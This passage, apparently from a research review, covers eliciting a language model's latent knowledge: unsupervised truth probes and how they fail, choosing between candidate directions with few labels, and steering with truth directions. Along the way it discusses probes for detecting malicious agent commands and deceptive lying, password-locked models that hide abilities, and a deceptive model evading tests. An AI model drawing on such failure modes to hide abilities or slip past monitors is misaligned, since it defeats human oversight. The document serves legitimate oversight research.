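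When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 AUROC except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe learns only from the number comparisons, so the proportion of safe commands can't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached there with balanced data.

The good results with incorrect arithmetic therefore didn't carry over to the command sequences. The prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious. When all the training sequences were safe, the right answer was always "No", as it was when every arithmetic solution was wrong.

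Scores were already low with balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe that sorts them by length will do little better than chance. The task could also have been easier than it should be, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method could use this difference to tell many of them apart without recognizing anything malicious.

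A developer could try to rebalance the data by using zero-shot prompting to label examples roughly, then sampling equal numbers with each label. Canavan and colleagues suggest this but do not test it, and they note that the other two conditions could interfere. If the rough labels follow political stance, for example, the developer will balance the data by stance instead of by truth.

Supervised probes face a similar shortage. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes on a model playing a game with a secret yes-or-no fact. Its remedy for the probes' failures is to include labelled deceptive examples in the training data, but someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have any. Balanced data also remain common in research on probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses datasets that are all roughly balanced, and warns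 that strong imbalance would matter for detecting rare events.

### When a question has no right answer

A model doesn't know the answer to some questions, and others have no factual answer. A useful method would give both kinds a middling score, so that people could tell them apart from questions the model can answer. Anyone who asks a model about unsolved research problems will have many such questions and will not know which they are.

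To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with normative political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used GPT-4o mini to write a question for each claim and make sure that no claim was objectively right or wrong. A good method would give very high truth scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to political claims.

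They measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and also its relative confidence. If G is the set of scores on arithmetic and P is the set of scores on politics, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets, so the measure is the share of that variance that comes from differences among the arithmetic scores. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

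| Pattern of scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure about arithmetic, unsure about politics | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Equally sure about both | 9 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Sorts arithmetic from politics | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |

Some methods ranked the arithmetic solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8. But every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets have the same average, 60% means that arithmetic scores are typically only about 22% further from that average than political scores. A user could not set a threshold that kept most of the arithmetic answers and discarded most of the political ones.

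CCS mostly learned to tell arithmetic from politics, which is another example of the salience problem. Bootstrapping ranked the arithmetic solutions well, but it treated political claims as ordinary factual claims and classified all the liberal ones as correct. Bootstrapping's failure seems more worrying for real use because its scores look sensible on every question that has an answer.

The researchers concede that mixing such different kinds of text is unrealistic, and that the contrast led some methods to sort by source. The contrast also makes their supervised comparison less informative. They trained a probe to score political claims at one half, and it did well, but it could have done so by recognizing the topic, so its success doesn't show that activations contain a general signal for "this question has no answer". A harder test would mix arithmetic the model can do with arithmetic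 it can't.

### What the tests leave out

Canavan and colleagues tested only prompting and probes, on two sizes of one model family. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing. The study did not fine-tune any model or test ICM itself or any weak-to-strong method, so its results don't directly refute Wen and colleagues' claims about fine-tuned ICM.

They do give some reason to expect similar problems. ICM and bootstrapping both build on the model's own earlier labels, so a salient feature that distorts one method's labels is likely to distort the other's. If those labels follow political stance, fine-tuning on them would teach the model to follow it more closely. ICM also labels every claim True or False, so it cannot mark a question as unanswerable. Weak-to-strong training may be less vulnerable to irrelevant features if the supervisor's labels don't follow them too.

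No test of fine-tuned ICM under all three conditions seems to have appeared by October 2026, though several studies cover parts of the gap. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied weak-to-strong training on data where an irrelevant feature accompanies the right label in most but not all examples. They propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, and report consistent, substantial improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training. This is encouraging evidence that irrelevant features can be handled, but the method starts from a supervisor's labels and would help less if the student were confident about the wrong feature.

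Wen and colleagues compared their AI agents with baselines that included fine-tuning a model on its own zero-shot labels. Most of the baselines recovered only about 20% of the performance gap on chat preferences, mathematics and code. The tests were difficult, but the researchers had tried to remove misleading patterns and had balanced right and wrong code solutions at every level of difficulty, so the tests don't show how the methods perform when such patterns or imbalances remain.

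Alizadeh and colleagues come closest to testing ICM on new kinds of data. Across four models, ICM agreed with human labels on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday moral judgements, and fine-tuning on its labels gave modest further gains. But one of their benchmarks excluded scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so it provides little evidence about how ICM handles questions without a clear answer.

They also used ICM to label 8,094 statements that various groups of people have, or should have, particular human rights. It made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with about 12% for base models without ICM. The test counts any failure to affirm a right as an error, so labelling every statement True would earn a perfect score, and ICM tends to assign uniform labels when no consistency rule prevents it. The result therefore can't show whether ICM would have detected a false statement among the true ones.

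### The case for a narrower aim

The evidence supports using these methods only where the wanted concept is plausibly the most salient one in the data and people can check a sample of the results. Judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and marking arithmetic solutions may qualify, but fact-checking political statements doesn't, at least with the models tested so far.

Concepts vary in how salient they are to a model, and the ICM results on moral judgements show how much this might matter. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on judging everyday right and wrong, but only from 52% to 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes are. Alizadeh and colleagues write that ICM appears effective only for concepts that are salient to the base model. The difference could also arise because the second task is harder, but in either case a user would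 need to measure it.

A small check often catches the worst failures. A method that has learned a feature unrelated to truth will get about 25 of 50 balanced questions right, and has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of getting 40 or more. The check works badly for rare events. If 1% of command sequences are malicious, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none, in which case good results wouldn't show whether the method can detect an attack. The check also can't rule out a feature that agrees with truth on every question people can answer but not on others.

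An obvious objection is that relying on people to check the answers gives up on the original problem. Anthropic introduced ICM to help align superhuman models whose behaviour people cannot reliably supervise. If people can check the answers, they could have labelled some training examples instead. A method that needs checking also adds nothing on the questions people cannot check, which are the ones researchers wanted it for.

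This is right about the hardest questions, but it overlooks tasks that people do badly even though the answers are on record. One example from the ICM experiments is guessing a blogger's gender, which the bloggers had stated themselves. Forecasts can also be checked once the outcome is known. Researchers can use such tasks to test whether unsupervised methods outperform human judgement before anyone relies on the methods elsewhere. Checking a few dozen answers also takes much less effort than labelling thousands, so the methods can save work even on tasks that people do well.

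None of this helps answer questions such as whether a superhuman system's plan contains a danger that nobody can recognize. The narrower aim excludes them because a method could fail on such questions without anyone noticing, and the stress tests give specific reasons to expect such failures.

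## Choosing among truth-like features with a few labels

Researchers can use a small set of checked answers both to detect that a method has failed and to choose which direction to keep when a search returns several. Burns and colleagues already used the test answers to choose which end of a CCS direction means "true". This amounts to one bit of supervision, the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

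In 2022, Burns proposed a two-stage plan for finding the beliefs of a superhuman model. A search for consistent features would first narrow an enormous number of possibilities to a short list that included the model's own beliefs. Burns thought a few more bits of information might then be enough to pick out those beliefs. He hoped to get this information without labels, but correct labels are the more obvious source.

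### Why the list might be short

Burns reasoned that a model will regularly represent a truth-like feature only if doing so helps it predict text. On a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would believe it. Representing whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely helps unless the prompt mentions him. Burns also considered a third candidate, what a misaligned AI system would say. He usually imagined one to three bits remaining after the first stage (two to eight candidates), but he thought ten bits (1,024 candidates) would make little difference.

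Farquhar and colleagues expected a much longer list of candidates, because every character a model can simulate may add one. Their experiments with Alice don't show whether they were right, since the prompts always described her. A search over varied questions might exclude characters who matter only to some prompts, but it would not exclude a general character, such as a well-informed adult, whose opinions help predict almost any text.

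A commenter on Burns's post argued that the list could be extremely long. Suppose the activations represent *d* unrelated facts, each on its own axis, with a statement at +1 and its negation at −1. Any direction that combines all the axes, each with a weight of +1 or −1, gives every statement and its negation opposite values, so it passes the consistency test. There are 2^*d* such directions, or eight for three facts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The commenter thought this exact encoding unlikely, but a model might well store facts in groups, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans don't, and many combinations of the groups would then pass the test.

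Another commenter objected that a model with a limited number of parameters cannot compute that many features, but the two were using "feature" differently. A model may compute fairly few things, yet combinations of them can still give a huge number of directions with a low CCS loss. Burns's short list therefore depends on the search finding features the model computes rather than arbitrary combinations, and the CCS loss does not ensure this.

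### How many labels the choice takes

Suppose eight candidates remain. If four of them predict "Yes" for a question and four predict "No", learning the correct answer halves the list. Two more questions that each split the remaining candidates evenly reduce it to two, then one. In general, choosing among *N* candidates takes log₂ *N* bits.

Researchers may not be able to find questions that split the list so neatly. If they draw questions at random and each wrong candidate errs on 20% of them, a given wrong candidate has a 0.8^*m* chance of answering *m* questions correctly. The chance that any of the seven wrong candidates survives is at most

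7 × 0.8^*m*

This is 0.052 after 22 questions and 0.041 after 23, so 23 correct labels are enough to keep the risk below 5%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Wrong candidates | How often each one errs | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 23 |
| 1,023 | 20% | 45 |
| About 10³⁰ | 20% | 325 |
| 7 | 2% | 245 |
| 7 | Never, on questions people can answer | No number is enough |

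Burns was right that ten bits would not be much worse than three. The length of the list matters much less than how often the wrong candidates differ from the right one. Very long lists are still a problem, because they tend to contain wrong candidates that rarely differ from the right one. In the commenter's example, some directions differ from the truth on only one fact in a hundred, so the 20% assumption fails.

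These numbers also apply only if the right candidate never errs. Real probes make mistakes, so researchers would have to keep the candidate with the best score instead of rejecting any that errs. If the right candidate is 20 percentage points more accurate than each of seven rivals, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% chance of choosing it with 248 labels. Fewer would usually be enough, because this bound covers the worst case.

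### When human labels cannot decide

The last row of the table is the human simulator problem again. If one candidate tracks the truth and another tracks what people believe, they differ only where people are wrong or don't know, and people cannot knowingly label those cases correctly.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides a small-scale version of this, using EleutherAI's models that make errors only when the prompt mentions Bob. A correct label on one of Bob's prompts can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's answer, but no label in the benchmark can distinguish the truth from what Alice would say.

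Researchers can get some decisive labels from questions that people often get wrong even though somebody knows the answer. Common misconceptions are the easiest to find. One commenter on Burns's post noted that a model might say breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Labels like these rule out a candidate feature that tracks popular belief, but not one that tracks what a well-informed person believes.

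Scientific results that surprised experts are a harder test. They must have come out after the model's training data ended, or a simulated expert would know them too. The model must also have been able to work them out in advance.

The same comment thread suggested collecting scientific statements that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, and recording a probe's predictions about them. If a candidate that tracks expert opinion errs on 20% of these, 14 settled statements would give a 95% chance of exposing it. More would be needed in practice, because the model's own beliefs about open questions will sometimes be wrong. The statements may take a long time to settle, and many important questions never get a clear answer.

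Burns's own suggestion requires no labels. On questions so hard that people have no opinion, a candidate that tracks human belief should give a probability near 50%, while one that tracks the model's beliefs should be confident if the model knows the answer. A commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, especially if someone is deceiving them. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no view, and the commenter agreed that this might work.

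Confidence is not good evidence of knowledge, though. In the 2026 stress tests, one method gave confident scores to political claims that had no right answer. A simulated AI system could also be confident about questions that people cannot answer.

For that case, Burns suggested a more speculative approach. If one candidate is the model's belief and the other is what a deceptive AI would say, they disagree on exactly the questions the deceiver would lie about. A model simulating the deceiver may need to represent when the deceiver is lying. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the deceiver's answers than from those behind the honest answers. Burns offered no experiment to support this, and a commenter worried that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all while people are testing it.

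### Methods that produce several candidates

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had already built a method with the same two stages, called DivDis, for classifying images and text. They illustrate it with training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn the animals or the backgrounds and get every training photograph right. DivDis tries to learn both, then chooses between them:

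1. Train a network with several outputs, called heads, so that every head gets the labelled examples right.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled examples where the features come apart, such as cows on sand, and penalize pairs of heads whose predictions depend on each other.
3. Label a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. If each head predicts "cow" half the time, the mutual information is one bit when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The penalty deliberately covers constant disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of another is still using the same feature. An optional further term discourages heads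 from giving every example the same label.

Selecting a classifier with a few labels works only if the first stage has produced the right candidate. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds, after removing every training example that showed a water bird against land or a land bird against water. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 82.4%. Two separately trained classifiers with the same selection step reached only 36.0%, because both relied on the background.

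When it had, very few labels were enough. On this kind of data, DivDis with four labels from the new photographs outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. In another experiment, a single label was enough if the researchers chose the example on which the heads differed most. Labelling random examples was less efficient, as one would expect from the arithmetic above. An appendix gives a guarantee that depends only on the number of heads and the gap between the best head and the second best.

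A harder test shows how the list can miss a candidate. Each example combined four small images, any of which was enough to predict the training label. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy, but the best for photographs of objects, the hardest type of image, reached only 53.4%, against an upper bound of 68.7%. A search may likewise miss the truth about a difficult question if that truth is a complicated feature for a model to compute.

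There are two further obstacles to using DivDis for latent knowledge. First, it chooses among its heads using labels from the new data. Anyone can label an image of a cow in a desert, but in ELK the new data are the questions people cannot answer. Second, DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, whereas the truth and informed human opinion agree far more often than chance. If one head had found either of them, it would be harder for another head to find the other.

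Burns had in mind a similar search, in which one finds a truth-like feature and then looks for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with the first. Fabien Roger's 20 orthogonal CCS directions show why the lack of correlation matters. They may all have given nearly the same answers, in which case they included only one real candidate. DivDis avoids this problem by comparing predictions instead of directions.

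PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, so it produces a list without a repeated search. While developing CCS, Burns noticed that a good direction was often one of the top two, even when it was not the first. Choosing between the two directions and deciding which end of the chosen one means "true" takes two bits.

A different approach shortens the list by using more of truth's logical structure. Another commenter suggested testing candidates on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on implications. If a candidate labels both P and "P implies Q" as true, it should also label Q as true. Consider the earlier probe that outputs "Yes" for every question about an animal. It labels "spiders are insects" as true and "Paris is in France" as false, so it should label the two claims joined by "and" as false. But the joined statement mentions an animal, so the probe labels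 it as true and fails the test.

Testing for consistency removes features such as topic, but a person's beliefs can also pass the test. The commenter hoped that a superhuman model's own beliefs would be more consistent than a person's, since working out every consequence of a fiction takes more effort than describing the real world. Researchers could then rank the candidate features by consistency instead of only passing or failing them. This assumes that the model does not use enough computation when simulating a person to make that person's views equally consistent.

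### How far a small labelling budget goes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured what a limited number of labels achieves without a list of candidate features. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, then looked for the best mixture at each budget. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. They trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

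| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in each prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

These are averages over three tasks, and differences of one or two points are within the variation between runs. Buying only weak labels worked best with very small budgets, which bought too few correct labels to train on, while buying only correct labels worked best with large budgets. At $257, a mixture worked best. If 90% of the labels are weak, that budget buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones.

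The price of 23 correct labels lies between the top two rows. Spending that much on training would leave the model at 60–70% accuracy on yes-or-no tasks, but in the counting example it would be enough to choose the right one of eight candidates. A short list therefore has a potential advantage, although the example assumes that the list exists and contains a good candidate.

Choosing which questions to label helped less than the counting example suggests. Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. Their method selects questions by one model's uncertainty, not by differences between candidates, so it can leave out questions that the model confidently gets wrong.

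Adding examples to the prompt brought gains of up to five points, and using weak rather than correct labels in them made little difference. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient in the model's activations. That fits the later finding that examples with random labels can elicit much of a base model's knowledge.

Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter Llama knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. Earlier training may have made this test especially easy for it, so the comparison is only weak evidence about size. Another limitation is that people know the answers to all the tasks.

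### Unlocking a hidden skill

A model can also have an ability that it normally doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance by fine-tuning without the password.

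On tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because longer answers are more informative and harder to memorize. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, far fewer than a whole program. True-or-false labels carry at most one bit each, so elicitation with them probably resembles the multiple-choice case.

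Fine-tuning on one recognizable type of problem also unlocked good performance on other types, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. This gives some hope that labels on questions people can answer might change a model's behaviour on questions they can't.

Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B, but often far worse than they were with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the performance if someone could recognize good answers and the weak demonstrations were good enough to start from. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating.

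These experiments also make the choice unusually easy. Training had given each model two clearly different ways to answer, so a demonstration only had to indicate which one to use. A model's own beliefs and its representation of what humans believe may overlap much more.

### Combining the search with easy labels

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues came close to testing the two-stage idea, using labels only from the easy number comparisons. They combined labels with an unsupervised score, as EleutherAI's VINC-S had done earlier, but they tested their combinations on the stress datasets.

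Their simplest hybrid trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped that the CCS loss would find concepts that are salient in the hard data and that the labels on the easy questions would exclude the irrelevant concepts.

The other new methods combine 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. One version uses consensus among the probes and no easy labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses a probe's answers if they match the group's on half of the examples or fewer. Without this step, probes pointing in opposite directions could cancel each other out. But if most of the probes follow the same irrelevant feature, the consensus will follow it too.

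The other version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of *a* receives a weight proportional to

exp((*a* − 0.5) / 0.1)

If one probe scores 0.9 and the other 127 score 0.5, the good probe gets 54.6 times the weight of each of the others, but only 30% of the total. The method averages the candidates, favoring the good ones, rather than choosing one.

The combinations helped in some cases. For example, every method tested except combining PCA directions sorted the political statements mainly by stance. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that none dominated because its scores varied more. This made the results worse on arithmetic with a professor's opinion added, so the more salient directions seem to have been useful there.

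None of the combinations was reliable. On the mixture of arithmetic and political claims, combining PCA directions by their success on the easy task ranked the arithmetic solutions poorly. Easy labels also have a basic limitation in excluding distractions. The number comparisons do not mention a professor, so they provide little information about whether a probe will follow one when the questions get harder.

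For malicious computer commands, training on the easy labels alone worked best, at least with the larger Llama model and training data that was almost all safe. Christiano had argued that adding labels to an unsupervised method can only help, but adding an unsupervised loss can make a probe worse when it would have done well with labels alone.

### Using the whole list

The commenter who had argued for an enormous number of truth-like features also proposed a way to avoid choosing among them. The proposal is to judge a plan by searching for the most consistent predictor that classifies it differently from obviously good plans. The plan passes if every such predictor is inconsistent. If the model represents the plan as bad, its own belief is one of the consistent predictors, so the plan fails regardless of what people would have thought of it.

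This helps avoid missing a danger that is part of the model's latent knowledge, but it causes false alarms. Suppose the list contains the model's own belief and seven other candidates, each of which wrongly marks a safe plan as bad 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a safe plan passes all seven with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so the test rejects 79% of safe plans. The commenter thought false alarms would be acceptable for many purposes if salience or simplicity could exclude the uninteresting predictors. Without such a filter, the test would reject almost every plan, because some consistent predictor would mark it as bad.

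## Testing whether a truth direction drives what the model does

A few correct labels can show which of several candidate directions best matches the truth on questions people can answer, but they cannot show that the language model uses that direction. A probe will pick up whatever in the activations correlates with truth, including by-products that no later layer uses.

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how language models choose between sentence structures. They extracted vectors from the models' activations that recorded, among other things, which structures a verb usually takes. Editing that information changed which structures the models preferred. The vectors also contained error signals that could have helped the models adapt to examples in the prompt, but the models did not use these signals when producing later text. Similarly,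 a probe can read the right answer from EleutherAI's quirky models while they give a wrong one.

An unused direction is a poor candidate for a model's beliefs, although use is only one of several standards for belief.

### Shifting a statement from false to true

Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth direction with an intervention called steering. They run the model on a false statement, add a vector pointing towards "true" to the activations at some layer, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If later layers use that direction, the model should behave as if the statement were true.

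In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first tested which activations to shift. They gave Llama 2 models two prompts that differed in one word, one with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and the other with the false statement that Chicago is. They then copied activations from the true prompt into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying affected the answer in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the activations over the end of the statement represented whether the whole statement was true, so they shifted only those.

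The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words. Each came after two worked examples and ended with "This statement is:". The directions came from statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, so a direction specific to its original topic would have had little effect.

The measure is the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". Then

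NIE = (PD_shifted − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

where PD_shifted is the value for false statements after the shift. Suppose PD is −0.4 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and the shift raises the false statements to 0.32. The shift has moved them 0.72 of a possible 0.9, so the NIE is 0.8. An NIE of zero means that the shift did nothing, and an NIE of one means that the model treated false statements just like true ones. The same calculation works in reverse for turning true statements into false ones.

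| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
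| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

The three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy didn't reveal these differences. In the causal test, CCS did about as well as logistic regression, the ordinary supervised probe, and both did worse than the difference-in-means probe. Logistic regression and difference-in-means both use labels, though in different ways, so CCS's lack of labels doesn't explain its weaker result.

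### Why equally accurate directions steer differently

According to Marks and Tegmark, a good classifier has to keep other features from causing errors, and this can turn its direction away from the one in which the model represents truth.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. Being true adds (1, 0) and being false adds (−1, 0). The statement's topic, which is unrelated to its truth, adds (0.5, 0.5) if the statement is about Europe and (−0.5, −0.5) if not. True statements then lie at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and false ones at (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5).

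Logistic regression tends towards the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels out Europe and gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The difference in means between true and false statements points along (1, 0). Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but steering with them has different effects. To make a false statement look true to the logistic probe, a researcher adds (1, −1), which equals (2, 0) plus (−1, −1). The (2, 0) is the full change from false to true, while the (−1, −1) is an irrelevant change, the full distance from "about Europe" to "not about Europe". Steering with the difference in means adds only (2, 0).

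This advantage depends on Europe coming up equally often in true and false statements. If most of the true statements were about Europe, the difference in means would also include some of the Europe feature.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between the two extremes, using the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and increasing λ reduces the effect of that variation on the direction. In the example, λ near zero gives (1, −1), λ = 0.25 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0).

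They tested this on three newer models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, with two concepts, truthfulness and whether a review is positive. A stronger push along any direction has larger effects, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for classifying was. When they repeated the test at ten depths in each network, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For reviews, a direction between the extremes steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but the gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for classifying and steering.

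The choice matters less when the two groups of activations are far apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared honesty directions found by logistic regression and by the difference in means. Their cosine similarity (1 means identical) averaged 0.94 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model whose groups overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the groups overlap, because it separates them better. But Sadeghi and Becker found that separating the groups better did not make a direction steer better, which counts against relying on that reason.

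### Steering free answers

Marks and Tegmark's models only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues had already tried steering a model while it wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes at every token the model wrote.

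Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. The score is the proportion of truthful answers times the proportion of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by declining to answer. Disturbance is the change in the model's predictions on ordinary text.

| Direction | Strength, in standard deviations | Score | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
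| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Supervised probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference-in-means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

CCS improved on a random direction by only about two points. As in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, it came close to the supervised probe at the same level of disturbance. But the test depended on labels, because Li and colleagues used the right answers to pair a truthful answer with a false one and to choose which end of the direction meant "true". The difference in means did much better but disturbed the model more than four times as much. Sadeghi and Becker designed their equal-disturbance comparison to avoid this kind of mismatch.

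The same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed reading and controlling concepts such as honesty through a network's overall activations rather than its individual parts. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the reading step compares activations on contrasting inputs, and the control step changes activations to steer the model. A common reading method works much like the PCA method and uses no truth labels. Researchers often reuse the direction it finds for control, though Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest this is not the best choice.

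### When an accurate direction has the wrong effect

Newer experiments show that even a difference-in-means direction can classify accurately without steering the model as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 model about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From an early layer onwards, the activations separated the two perfectly. But steering with the difference in means made the model refuse fewer questions about invented things and make up more answers. Galeone and colleagues think the direction had captured differences in how the prompts were built.

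They had more success with directions taken from the weights that turn activations into words. One of these directions always stopped the model from wrapping its output in unwanted formatting marks, while none of 100 random directions did. The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction did not predict whether steering would work, so they could find out only by running the intervention.

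Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure for truth itself in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a probe on many kinds of truth together, including facts, logic, fiction, ethics and cases where a model changes its answer to please a user. The probe was accurate on all of them. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering with the probe's general direction lowered this difference by 0.07, making the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. Directions for particular kinds of truth raised it by 0.05 on average.

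These effects are small, and the helpful directions mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, and that the model uses only the specific ones. The general direction also mixes factual truth with pleasing the user, and the direction for pleasing the user did even more harm on its own.

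The effect of a direction can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that pushed a model to answer "yes" to every question in simple contexts. On questions about chakras, shifting the model along this direction had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation on the subject. On questions about consciousness, a prior conversation did not reverse the effect.

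None of these newer studies tested CCS, so the direct evidence on steering with it comes mostly from the Llama models of 2023.

### What an effect on the answer leaves open

If a shift changes the model's answer, the direction matters for the answer. It may still represent something other than what the model knows.

A supposed truth direction may represent what the model is about to say. In the game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model learns to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on trials with an ally could be detecting either the bit or the model's coming answer, since the two match in those trials. The same ambiguity affects a probe trained only on Alice's prompts in the quirky models. For a Gemma 2 model that lied to the rival every time, the ally-trained probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, ranking the rival's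 trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. Steering the model in trials with an ally could not have shown whether the ally-trained probe was detecting the bit or the answer, because steering along either direction would change the answer.

Marks and Tegmark partly guarded against this by leaving the activations at the last token alone and by finding their directions on statements without a question attached. But another of their results shows that an effect on the answer is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. They computed a difference in means between passages that ended in a likely word and passages that ended in an unlikely one, using text that was neither true nor false. On the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction had an NIE of 0.70 for turning false statements into true ones, more than twice that of either logistic regression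 or CCS trained on the cities and their negations. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a direction for probable text could have passed the test. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain the result.

They also acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about truth probes, which may track whether a text is coherent or likely instead of whether the model believes it.

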